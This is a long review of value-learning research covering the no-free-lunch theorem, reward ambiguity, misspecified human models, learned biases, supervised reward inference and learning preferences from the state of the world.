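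They also made the stronger conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs over the true one. In the usual form of this preference, each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, so 100 extra bits would put the true pair at a disadvantage of 2¹⁰⁰ to one. They gave good reasons to expect the true pair to be complex, but no proof. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier opinions, about which choices are irrational, so a policy alone does not seem to determine which account is right. The theorem establishes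 only that a preference for simplicity gives the true pair no useful advantage, but that is enough to rule out Occam's razor as a solution.

One proposed repair was to count a program's running time as well as its length, but suitably written versions of the degenerate pairs run about as fast as the policy itself. Another was to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but an opponent can satisfy that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others. A commenter on Armstrong's *Reward learning summary*, a forum post that predates the series, proposed scoring each planner by how much reward it earns on average across randomly chosen reward functions, and treating high scorers as more probable because evolution would favour them. This would make anti-rational planners very unlikely, but a perfectly rational planner would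 score highest, so the observer would lean towards concluding that Alice simply likes to wait. The proposal also replaces the preference for simplicity with a belief about what kind of planner a person has.

### What normative assumptions add

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that the observer needs beliefs of this kind, which they called normative assumptions. These are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that no observation can supply, and they allow an algorithm to choose among compatible pairs. Examples would be "people regret their mistakes" and "people are roughly rational when choosing a route to work". The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, yet people constantly judge one another's wants and weaknesses, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann inferred that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation.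 Shah made much the same guess in the series.

Their example is a poker player who holds a full house and calls against an opponent, Bob, who has been betting very confidently. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. For this decision, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. An observer who could inspect her reasoning might find a calculation about cards, or one about Bob's manner, and so learn which she wanted. This inference relies on the normative assumption that the parts of her reasoning mean what they appear to mean. The parts of a human brain aren't labelled like those of a program, so someone would have to identify them before making that assumption.

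How strong the assumptions have to be is an open question. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a few minimal ones would be enough and that the rest could be learned from data. They cited an early attempt to learn a planner that starts out close to noisy rationality. Armstrong was more doubtful in *Reward learning summary*, where he thought that human values would remain underdefined and open to manipulation even with such assumptions, and that settling them would be more like defining values than discovering them.

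### The older ambiguity, when the planner is known

Researchers in IRL had known since 2000 that many reward functions can explain Alice's behaviour, even if the observer is certain that she is perfectly rational. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what she does. This ambiguity is milder than the kind that arises when nobody knows her planner, because some of it is harmless and observing her in other environments removes much of the rest. If her planner is unknown, observing her in more environments need not help.

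The best-known source of the milder ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount rate, the factor that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a woman can walk to her office through a park or along a road. Set Φ to 10 in the park and 0 everywhere else. Entering the park now gives her an extra 0.9 × 10 = 9 units. Leaving it on the next step loses her 10 units, or 9 after discounting. The two cancel, so her reasons for taking either route are unchanged. Someone who loves entering parks and hates leaving them (R′) therefore behaves the same way as someone who doesn't care about either (R).

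A second source of ambiguity involves chance. Suppose someone gladly pays to join a coin toss. She may receive 10 units of reward for heads and nothing for tails, or 5 units either way. Her expected reward is the same in both cases, so her choices are too. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call this kind of change in reward a redistribution. By their account, Cao and colleagues (2021) had already studied particular planners, and Kim and colleagues (2021) particular classes of task. Skalse and colleagues considered many kinds of data and worked out what each leaves undetermined about the reward, assuming unlimited data.

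| What the observer sees | What he still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfectly rational person, including every optimal action | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational person | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour | Only the reward for events that cannot happen |
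| Noisy comparisons between whole histories | Shaping that treats all starting states alike, and the reward for events that nobody can reach |
| Error-free comparisons between short stretches | The scale of the reward, and in some environments nearly everything except the order and sign of single-step rewards |

The standard preference model in RLHF assumes that comparisons are noisy, and noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the error rate depends on how much the options differ. If a judge with β = 1 prefers the better of two options 73% of the time, an observer can work out that they differ by one unit, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only which is better. But this relies on errors that follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues point out that many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the difference.

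In a fixed environment most of this ambiguity does no harm, because every reward function that fits the data has the same best policy. It can cause harm when the environment changes. Suppose the coin in the example now lands heads 90% of the time. Someone who receives 10 for heads and nothing for tails expects 9 units, while someone who receives 5 either way still expects 5. A third person, who receives −100 for heads and 110 for tails, would have behaved like the other two when the coin was fair, but now expects to lose 79 units. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever an action's outcome probabilities change, a reward function that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any expected value. The result covers a very wide range of data sources, but it applies only if the reward can depend on the outcome as well as on the state and the action.

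This is close to Shah's worry about situations that no human has faced. The theorem makes that worry precise, even when the observer knows the person's planner exactly. But it also suggests a partial remedy, because data from several environments can rule out reward functions that data from one cannot.

### How wrong can the behaviour model be?

The series' other main objection was misspecification, which Steinhardt and Evans illustrated with toy examples. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly which errors a model can tolerate under two standards. The weaker standard requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

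The assumption of perfect rationality tolerates no error by either standard. By the weaker standard, the Boltzmann model recovers a reward function with the right best policies for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. By the stronger standard, it tolerates only a wrong value of the reliability parameter β, and a third common model, in which people maximise reward while keeping their behaviour as random as possible, tolerates only a wrong weight on randomness.

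The condition for the weaker standard separates noise from bias. A person who usually does the best thing and sometimes slips meets it. Alice, in Steinhardt and Evans's example, usually does the wrong thing because she waits day after day, so the guarantee doesn't cover her. Because the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, the Boltzmann model must go wrong for at least some reward functions that a person with her bias might have.

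None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount rate, which surprised Skalse and Abate because researchers often choose that number somewhat arbitrarily. In the park example, an observer who assumes a discount rate of 0.9 cannot tell whether the shaped reward is there, and thinks it doesn't matter. But if the true rate is 0.5, entering the park still earns 9 units while leaving it loses only 5, so the shaped reward favours the park by 4. The models are also not robust to a wrong account of what actions lead to, which matters for people with mistaken beliefs, because they choose according to what they think will happen.

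These negative results concern exact agreement, so they do not distinguish a reward function that is nearly right from one that is disastrous. Skalse and Abate expected a small error in the discount rate to do only a little damage. They proposed measuring the distance between reward functions instead, and in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* they studied how large the errors are.

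*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how the size of the errors in a model of human behaviour affects the reward function inferred with it, and reports both negative and positive results. The negative result is that when actions vary continuously, a model can be arbitrarily close to the person's real behaviour, in every state and for every possible reward, and still yield a reward function that is badly wrong. In the paper's example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and her preferences depend on a hidden parameter θ, also between 0 and 1, with low values of θ favouring low numbers. The model describes her almost perfectly. Its only error is that it underestimates, by a factor of a billion, how likely she is to choose from one tiny interval when θ is below 0.001. Suppose that interval lies around 0.9 and she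 picks 0.9. Under the model, this is evidence for a high θ, but the best explanation is a θ close to zero.

The construction is plainly adversarial, since it places the person's one peculiarity exactly where the data happen to fall. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that exclude it. They assumed, roughly, that an action which loses appeal as a reward parameter rises does not regain it as the parameter rises further. (The technical name is strong log-concavity.) Under that assumption

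expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between person and model

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the divergence measures how far apart the two sets of choice probabilities are. As the model of the person improves, the limit on the error falls in proportion.

They derived a similar limit for a wrong discount rate. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate, because a small error in the discount rate can prevent exact agreement and still leave the inferred reward close to the true one. In practice, the limit is loose. With four actions, rewards of at most one unit and discount rates of 0.8 and 0.9, it allows a divergence of up to 40. With rates of 0.98 and 0.99, which are ten times closer together, it allows 400, because errors accumulate over a longer future. The limit therefore guarantees eventual improvement, but not that any particular model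 is good enough.

The experiments were more encouraging. Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, overconfident or still learning, and collected demonstrations from ten real people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards the way these people actually played. But the unknown reward in each experiment was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. The results are good evidence for learning goals in a limited task, but very weak evidence about learning a utility function for everything a person cares about.

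Knowing what kind of bias people have appears to matter more for inferring their goals than how biased they are. In simulations reported in *Human irrationality* (2021), an observer who always assumed Boltzmann-rationality did far worse than one who knew the type of irrationality, and this gap was much larger than the differences between types. One simulated person looked at most four steps ahead, so she went to a nearby reward without noticing a distant one. The observer who assumed Boltzmann-rationality concluded that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one. A systematic bias does little damage if the observer knows about it, which supports Christiano's view that modelling mistakes is the main task.

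### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work often accepts that the data will leave several reward functions standing, and asks what an AI system should do then. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most existing methods in effect pick one of the surviving reward functions arbitrarily and act as if it were true. They propose choosing the action whose worst loss, across all surviving reward functions, is smallest:

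choose x to minimise the maximum over r of Loss(r, x)

For the three explanations of Alice's waiting, the rule selects the coin toss, with a worst loss of half a unit. Lazzati and Metelli call this remaining loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. A designer can use it to decide whether to deploy the system or collect more data first, whereas Skalse and colleagues' framework gives only a yes or no. The rule ignores probabilities, so it would select the coin toss even if the observer were 90% sure that Alice is rational. It also needs a list of surviving reward functions, and drawing up that list requires assuming a planner. Without any such assumption, every reward function survives and the loss is again half the maximum, as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

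*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses an explicit convention to select one reward function. In the model where people keep their behaviour as random as possible, the logarithm of a person's choice probabilities is a reward function that explains her choices. If Alice waits 90% of the time, a reward of −0.11 for waiting and −2.30 for working reproduces her behaviour exactly, without requiring her to consider the future. This is a noisy version of Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. The paper proves that every other solution differs from this one by potential shaping, and that a convention such as "doing nothing earns zero" selects exactly one. Comparing two policies in the same environment, with the same discount rate, requires no convention, because all the solutions give the same difference. The convention matters when the environment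 changes. If people don't decide as the model assumes, the method still returns a definite reward function, but it may not be theirs.

Other researchers have asked the reverse question of what people can infer about an AI system by watching it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise and that it is competent in its training environment, but doesn't know its world model, meaning its internal account of what causes what. In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure varies. Doctors then want to use it on patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Under one world model, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%, while under another the first succeeds for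 80% and the second for 40%. Both models match everything the observer saw in training, so the observer cannot predict which treatment the system will choose.

Bellot and colleagues derive an exact condition under which the observer can at least rule out a decision. This condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were common in training. Here the observer can tell from the data only that the system's own estimate of the second treatment's advantage lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. So even an observer who knows an agent's goals can fail to predict what it will do in a new setting, because he does not know its beliefs.

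Economists have long faced the combined problem, in which neither goals nor beliefs are visible. Someone who carries an umbrella may think rain 80% likely and value staying dry at 5 units, or think it 20% likely and value staying dry at 20. Either way, the umbrella is worth 4 units to her. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys IRL together with the branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. The two fields independently developed nearly the same mathematics, and in both, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Economists use the inferred preferences to predict how people would respond to a new policy, such as a change in Denmark's tax on new cars, so they too must consider how preferences transfer to a changed environment.

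Rawat and Rust also describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Google Maps researchers used a model with 360 million parameters to infer travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and improved the quality of its route recommendations by 16 to 24%. Christiano had named driving as the sort of domain where goal inference should work. The theorems don't rule out this success, because the assumption that people choose sensibly is close to true here and the system uses the inferred preferences in much the same environment as the one they were learned from.

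### Whom these papers cite

The theorem reached this literature independently of the series. Armstrong and Mindermann posted their paper in December 2017, a year before Shah published the essays, so they could not have drawn on them, though they thank him among many others in their acknowledgements. Skalse and colleagues cite the theorem but not the series, as do Skalse and Abate, while Hong and colleagues cite neither. Skalse and Abate rather oddly list the theorem among attempts to learn a behaviour model from data, when its point is that data alone cannot supply one.

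The vocabulary is further evidence of this. Skalse and Abate use the term "behavioural models" and Hong and colleagues use "human models", but neither paper uses Shah's "mistake model". Even *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), which Shah wrote with Freedman and Dragan, lists an essay with the same title as Steinhardt and Evans's and dates it February 2017, well before Shah reposted it.

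This may be partly because conference papers seldom cite forum essays, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since Armstrong and Mindermann link to a LessWrong post and the choice-set paper cites an essay. The series' ideas could also have spread through personal contact without being cited. Four of the five people who wrote the 2022 paper on partial identifiability were affiliated with CHAI, Shah's old research centre, during at least part of the work, and Hong and Dragan were at Berkeley. But the work follows naturally from the theorem and from older research on IRL, so the series is not needed to explain it.

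Both papers by Skalse and his co-authors, and the one by Hong and colleagues, cite a different work by Shah, a 2019 experiment in which he and others tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them.

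## Can a machine learn human biases and human goals together?

Inferring a person's goals from her behaviour requires some assumption about how she plans, but the no-free-lunch theorem leaves open how strong that assumption has to be. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for weak assumptions that would still let a neural network learn a person's biases from data.

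Their example is a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would conclude that she underestimated the work. An AI system that attributed her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing, and delete her draft so that she could write it again. Any list of biases that engineers write by hand will be wrong about somebody, so a natural alternative is to have the system learn the biases.

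### How the method works

Shah and his co-authors represented the person's planner with a neural network that takes a map of the environment and a reward function and returns a policy. Its design copies value iteration, a standard procedure that calculates how good each location is by looking one move ahead, then two, and so on. The network learns the details, including how often a move succeeds, from examples, so it can learn to plan like someone who overestimates her chances.

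The network is differentiable, which means that researchers can calculate how a small change to its settings or its inputs would change the policy it returns. They can therefore use it in two directions:

learn the planner: hold r fixed and adjust θ to minimise Mismatch(f(w, r; θ), π)

infer the reward: hold θ fixed and adjust r to minimise Mismatch(f(w, r; θ), π)

Here w is the map, r is the reward function, θ is the network's settings, f is the policy the network returns, and π is the policy the person actually follows.

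Both of the paper's algorithms assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments. In practice, a single network had to fit her behaviour in every task. The assumption discourages planners that do something arbitrary in each new environment, but it doesn't exclude the anti-rational planner with a reversed reward, which fits her behaviour perfectly in every task. Each algorithm needs a further assumption to exclude that planner.

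Algorithm 1 assumes that the researchers already know what the person wants in some tasks. It trains the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and infers the rewards in 1,000 others.

Algorithm 2 uses no known rewards and assumes instead that the person is close to rational. It first trains the network to imitate a perfectly rational agent in 7,000 simulated tasks. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour in 8,000 tasks. Training changes the network in small steps, so the hope is that it will learn the person's biases without drifting to a planner that models her as acting against her own goals. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Shah about the paper in December 2020, found this a strange way to impose an assumption, because the assumption's strength depends on incidental choices such as how long training lasts. He suggested penalising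 the network for moving away from rationality. Shah replied that he had used the first approach that occurred to him, and that a penalty seemed better.

### When a wrong model did better

The tests took place in simulated grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. A move sometimes failed and sent the agent sideways. Besides a perfectly rational agent, Shah and colleagues simulated five biased ones:

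- a naive hyperbolic discounter, who stops at a small reward on the way to a large one
- a sophisticated discounter, who foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route around it
- a myopic agent, who never notices distant rewards
- an overconfident agent, who walks close to penalties because she underestimates the risk of slipping
- an underconfident agent, who takes needlessly long detours

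Each of the six also had a noisy version, which chose among moves with Boltzmann probabilities. To score an inferred reward function, the researchers had a perfect planner maximise it and measured how much of the highest possible true reward the planner collected. These are the averages:

| Method | Six agents without noise | Six noisy agents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assuming perfect rationality | 96% | 48% |
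| Network, assuming perfect rationality | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assuming Boltzmann-rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 87% | 92% |
| Algorithm 2 (person close to rational) | 87% | 86% |
| Algorithm 2 without the rational starting point | 3% | 3% |

Among the methods that used a network, learning the biases was best overall, but the gain came mostly from not having to know in advance whether the agent was noisy. On agents without noise, both algorithms only matched a network that assumed perfect rationality, and on noisy agents Algorithm 2 beat a network that assumed Boltzmann-rationality by one point. Knowing some of the rewards helped less than Shah had expected. It helped a lot only with the two noisy discounters, where Algorithm 1 scored about 99% and Algorithm 2 about 76%.

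The exact planner did best on all six agents without noise, although its assumption was false for five of them. Replacing exact calculation with a network that only approximates planning hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. The scoring also favoured the simple assumption. As Shah explained to Filan, success in these grids mostly depends on finding the square with the highest reward, and an agent who eventually walks there reveals it, however odd her route. The exact planner's lowest score without noise was 88%, on the myopic agent, who may never go there. With noisy agents its assumption could be disastrous, and it scored only 9% on the noisy but otherwise rational one. The paper reports no results for an exact planner that assumes noise, which Shah expected to beat the network version.

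Without the rational starting point, the last method in the table learned rewards that were almost useless, as the theorem suggests. Yet it predicted all twelve agents' moves in new grids better than any other method. For the rational agent, it predicted 72% of moves correctly, against 64% for the full Algorithm 2. The exact planner predicted only 26% but recovered 98% of the reward. Steinhardt and Evans had warned that a model can predict people well and still be wrong about their values. This network, trained in the ordinary way, had that problem, so a designer who chose between these methods by their predictions would have picked the one that learned rewards worst.

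All twelve agents were simulated, and each had one bias that applied to every task. The paper calls this a strong assumption, since real people probably have different biases in different kinds of tasks.

### Which came first, the experiments or the series?

The paper appeared in June 2019, four months after the series ended, and CHAI's *Rohin Publishes "Learning Biases and Rewards Simultaneously"* (2019) announced Shah's summary of it that July. But the research is older. Shah told Filan that it was his first project at CHAI and that he was working on it about two and a half years before the interview, which would be around the middle of 2018. At the time he still held the view of alignment that he later argued against in the series.

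Shah did the work before the series began, so the series did not prompt it; the paper came out afterwards only because publication took a while. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists the project, under an earlier title, among the ways that ambitious value learning might succeed, and adds that it "does still make assumptions". In the Future of Life Institute podcast of December 2018, Shah said he had become less optimistic about IRL "partly because of my research on systematic biases". The experiments therefore contributed to the series' pessimism.

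The paper cites Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and the original versions of three essays that Shah reposted, one by Christiano, one by Steinhardt, and one by Steinhardt and Evans. Much of the first part of the series therefore seems to have come from what Shah read for this project.

The results alone would not justify the series' conclusion. In the podcast, Shah described them as "somewhere in the middle", perhaps on the negative side, and he expected that IRL algorithms could one day match people's ability to read one another. He still would not want a system to optimise a utility function inferred this way far into the future. Better experimental results would have answered his objection about mistake models, but not this objection to long-term optimisation.

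By 2020 Shah was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour and then optimising it perfectly would not work, and he told Filan he was "not at all convinced" that the paper would matter for aligning very general AI. He still thought that AI systems should infer preferences as part of trying to help. A system asked to design a city, for example, might read about urban planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with whoever gave it the job. Filan guessed that learning from demonstrations would make up about a fifth of this, but Shah thought it would be much less.

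Shah had also grown more sympathetic to the Boltzmann model. He now thought it mattered most that a model gives every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one. He still expected it to mistake systematic errors for preferences. A system that observes someone fastening her seat belt and eating a lot of cake might infer that she wants to avoid dying in a violent accident but doesn't mind dying of a diet-related disease. An observer can always keep assuming that people are rational by attributing more specific preferences to them.

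### Why a known bias can help

*Human irrationality*, by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Dragan, one of Shah's co-authors on the 2019 paper, examines what happens when the observer does know the bias. The three found that some irrational people were easier to learn from than perfectly rational people, whom they had expected to be the easiest.

One example is a driver merging into traffic. If she is rational, she merges the same way whether or not she cares about speed, so an observer learns nothing about her preference. If she is short-sighted, she starts to overtake on the right when she wants speed and stays in her lane when she is content to go slowly. Her bias makes her behaviour depend on her preference, so an observer who knows about the bias can infer her preference from her behaviour.

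In information theory, when the observer's model of the person is correct,

average uncertainty left = uncertainty beforehand − information in the behaviour

A rational driver's behaviour carries no information about a preference that never affects it. If both preferences are equally likely beforehand, the short-sighted driver's behaviour carries one bit, which is enough to identify the driver's preference. Chan and his co-authors proved that there are cases where rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward and some irrational behaviour reveals as much as any behaviour could.

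They then simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. The eight included noise, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control over random events. After 30 steps of behaviour, seven of the eight were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength, and optimism was the most informative. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses. The comparison used each bias at its most informative strength. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder, so the result doesn't mean that biases usually help.

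An observer who wrongly treats a biased person as merely noisy can do worse than one who ignores her behaviour. The researchers scored each inference by −log P, where P is the probability it gives to the true reward function. If all 64 reward functions are equally likely at first, an observer who learns nothing gives the true one a probability of 1/64, for a penalty of 6 bits. An observer whose wrong model makes him confident in another reward function might give the true one a probability of one in a million, for a penalty of about 20 bits.

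An observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noise. This is encouraging for the suggestion in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* to work with an imperfect mistake model. But somebody still has to find out which biases people have, and real people have a mixture, including some that psychologists may not have discovered. The researchers used simulations partly because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer.

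### Learning directly from labelled examples

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train an ordinary machine learning system to predict the reward from people's behaviour, without using a planner. The system learns from tasks in which the researchers know both how people behaved and what the reward was.

For Alice, the procrastinator from the series, the data might record when thousands of people with papers to write worked on them and how much each person cared. If many of those who waited until day nine cared a great deal, the system learns that waiting is weak evidence of indifference, without needing a theory of procrastination.

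One part of the system condenses several examples of behaviour, z, into a summary of the task. Another part uses this summary to predict the reward in any state s. Training minimises the average of

(predicted reward in s, given z − true reward in s)²

Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the prediction approaches the probability-weighted average of the reward functions that could have produced the behaviour. Maximising this average gives the best expected result possible given that behaviour. The proof requires a sufficiently flexible model, training that finds the best possible fit, and labelled states from everywhere the system might go. New behaviour must also come from the same distribution as the training examples.

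The ambiguity in the no-free-lunch theorem remains. Suppose that, of every ten people who wait, waiting is worth 1 to nine and −1 to the tenth, who is anti-rational, while working is worth 0 to all of them. The system predicts a reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for waiting, so it lets everyone wait and fails the tenth person. It learned the proportions from the labels and could not have learned them from behaviour alone. Shah had objected in the series that a system which averages over its uncertainty still maximises a single utility function. This system does so, and the theorem shows only that this is right on average.

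Schwarzer and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or move an object there. They trained the method on 1,280 tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 states labelled with their reward. A score of 1 means the arm, or the object, ended at the goal, and 0 means it got no closer.

| Task and behaviour | Score with inferred reward | Score with true reward |
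|---|---|---|
| Move an object, after watching gestures towards the goal | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Reach a point, after watching an arm circle the wrong place | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Move an object, after watching an arm circle the wrong place | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Standard methods that imitate the demonstrator or assume the demonstrator is competent scored zero or less in all three cases. The gestures never involved picking anything up, so there was nothing useful to imitate. Demonstrators who missed in a consistent way did little harm because the system could learn the error and reverse it, but random errors destroyed information that the system could not recover. This agrees with what *Human irrationality* reports about known biases.

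The method also recovered nearly all of the reward for all twelve agents on the grids from the 2019 paper, matching or beating Algorithm 1 on each. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it succeeds because it avoids learning a planner and then inverting it. If so, the 2019 paper was right to blame its losses on the network planner, and its mixed results are weak evidence about whether biases can be learned when some rewards are known. The new method can't be used on the harder problem that Algorithm 2 addressed, where no rewards are known.

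The method needs many labels. With 80 training tasks and 100 labelled states in each, the score for reaching a point after watching the circling arm fell from 0.93 to 0.50, and the score for moving an object from 0.78 to 0.02. Where the labels did not cover every region the robot might explore, the system sometimes predicted high rewards in the wrong places, and the robot went there. This is a small case of Goodhart's law. Designers often prevent it by keeping a robot close to what its demonstrators did, but that makes no sense when the demonstrators did the wrong thing. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest keeping the robot near labelled states or collecting new labels in the states it visits.

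### Where the labels would come from

In these experiments the labels came from the simulator. With human subjects, researchers can sometimes set up small tasks in which the rewards are known. Filan mentioned that economists pay participants in some experiments with lottery tickets, because two tickets double the chance of winning and so are worth exactly twice as much as one to anyone who maximises expected utility. Researchers have no similar way to measure how much Alice cares about her paper. They could ask her, but they would then be assuming that people are right about what they want, which is another mistake model.

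The method therefore needs an assumption about its training data instead of a theory of human error. This helps where people can judge the outcome, because designers can check labels and add more where the system fails, without understanding why people err. It gives less reason for the series' pessimism about mistake models in limited domains, where Shah already expected narrow value learning to be useful. But ambitious value learning would need correct labels for situations that no human has faced, and the guarantee doesn't cover behaviour unlike the training examples.

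### People who are still learning what they like

All of these methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. She learns how much she enjoyed each film, but a recommendation system observes only her choices. In a purely theoretical analysis, they examine what such a system could infer under two models of how she learns.

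In the first model, she is a no-regret learner. Her regret is the enjoyment she has missed by not choosing the best option every time, and it grows more slowly than the number of choices, so that the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. The system can then use a very simple rule, which is to assume that she likes best whatever she chose last. If no choice can cost her more than one unit, then after T choices

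system's total loss ≤ 1 + her total regret

The system thus learns her favourite almost as fast as she does, but it may learn nothing else. Suppose she watches only thrillers. She might dislike everything else, or she might enjoy all genres equally and have no reason to switch. She has no regret in either case, and the system could not distinguish them however long it watched her. If the thrillers run out, the system has no basis for choosing what to recommend next. Abdel Sadek and colleagues accept that knowing only the best option may not be very useful in practice, since designers often want a reward function that still works in a different environment.

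In the second model, she makes Boltzmann choices based on her current estimates of how much she likes each option, and these estimates converge on the truth. Now her less frequent choices reveal how much she likes the alternatives. The system counts how often she has chosen each option and takes logarithms:

estimated reward of a = (1/β) × log(share of choices that were a) + a constant

Suppose β is 1 and thrillers are really worth one unit more to her than comedies. Her first 100 choices are random, but after that she knows her own taste and picks thrillers 73% of the time. The system would estimate the difference at about 0.89 units after 1,000 choices and about 0.99 after 10,000. Her early exploration distorts the estimate less and less, though the distortion would take more than a lifetime of film choices to fade. If the total error in her estimates grows no faster than √T, the total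 error in the system's estimates grows only slightly faster, roughly as √(T log T), so its average error also approaches zero.

This guarantee holds only if the system has the correct value of β, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the Boltzmann model does not realistically describe people's limited reasoning. They also leave several cases as conjectures. The work comes from Berkeley and was supported by a grant to CHAI, but it cites neither the series nor the 2019 experiments.

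Both models assume that the viewer has fixed tastes and is only discovering them. In the 2018 podcast, Shah worried about values that change because the world changes. His example was a society where people can copy themselves as software. Someone who now believes that every person's vote should count equally might reconsider when one person can make a million copies and decide an election. A system that had observed her past votes would have no evidence of what she would want then, and she may have no view for it to discover.

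## What can the state of the world reveal about human preferences?

All of these methods need a record of what people did. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) asked how much an AI system could learn without such a record, just by looking at a place where people had been living. People arrange their rooms to suit themselves, so a robot entering a room for the first time has evidence about what the room's owner wants. For example, an intact vase in the middle of a busy route suggests that somebody has been walking around it.

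The paper addresses the problem of a robot that does what its owner asks but damages something she forgot to mention. Alice tells her robot to go to a purple door, and its reward function rewards it only for being there. The shortest path runs over a vase. The robot can predict that the vase will break, but its reward function does not penalize this. People easily forget to mention such things because their surroundings already satisfy most of their preferences. In *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, a blog post about the research, Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) describe a robot waiter that earns a point for each dish it serves. This gives it a reason to hurry, even if it knocks over the wine, and no reason to avoid serving empty plates.

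A common remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but this also discourages changes that people want. A robot sent for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine. Shah and Krasheninnikov wanted the robot to learn which changes its owner would mind.

People seem to make such inferences easily. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) describes someone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. She is immediately careful, though nobody has told her to be and she has probably never been in that situation before. A house of cards doesn't form by itself, so somebody must have cared enough to put in the effort.

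### Adding up the pasts

The 2019 algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), looks for the reward function that best explains the state in which the robot finds the world. It assumes that the reward in a state s is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases:

r(s) = θ₁f₁(s) + θ₂f₂(s) + …

The robot knows the features f and has to infer the weights θ. It assumes that Alice is Boltzmann-rational and has been acting for some number of steps. With a recording of those steps, it could use ordinary IRL. But it sees only the final state, s₀, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led there:

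P(s₀ | θ) = sum of P(past | θ) over every past that ends in s₀

The algorithm calculates the probability of one past by multiplying together the probability of each choice Alice made, given θ, and the probability of what followed from each choice.

Suppose Alice has crossed a room twice. Each time, she could walk straight over the vase, saving one unit of effort, or go around it, either to the left over a carpet or to the right over bare floor. She loses v units if the vase breaks. For simplicity, assume she considers each crossing separately, with β = 1. Four of the nine possible pasts leave the vase intact.

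| Alice... | v | Probability of each past that fits | Probability that the vase is intact | Probability of this attitude, if all three were equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants the vase intact | 3 | 0.219 | 0.877 | 83% |
| doesn't care | 0 | 0.045 | 0.180 | 17% |
| wants it broken | −3 | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

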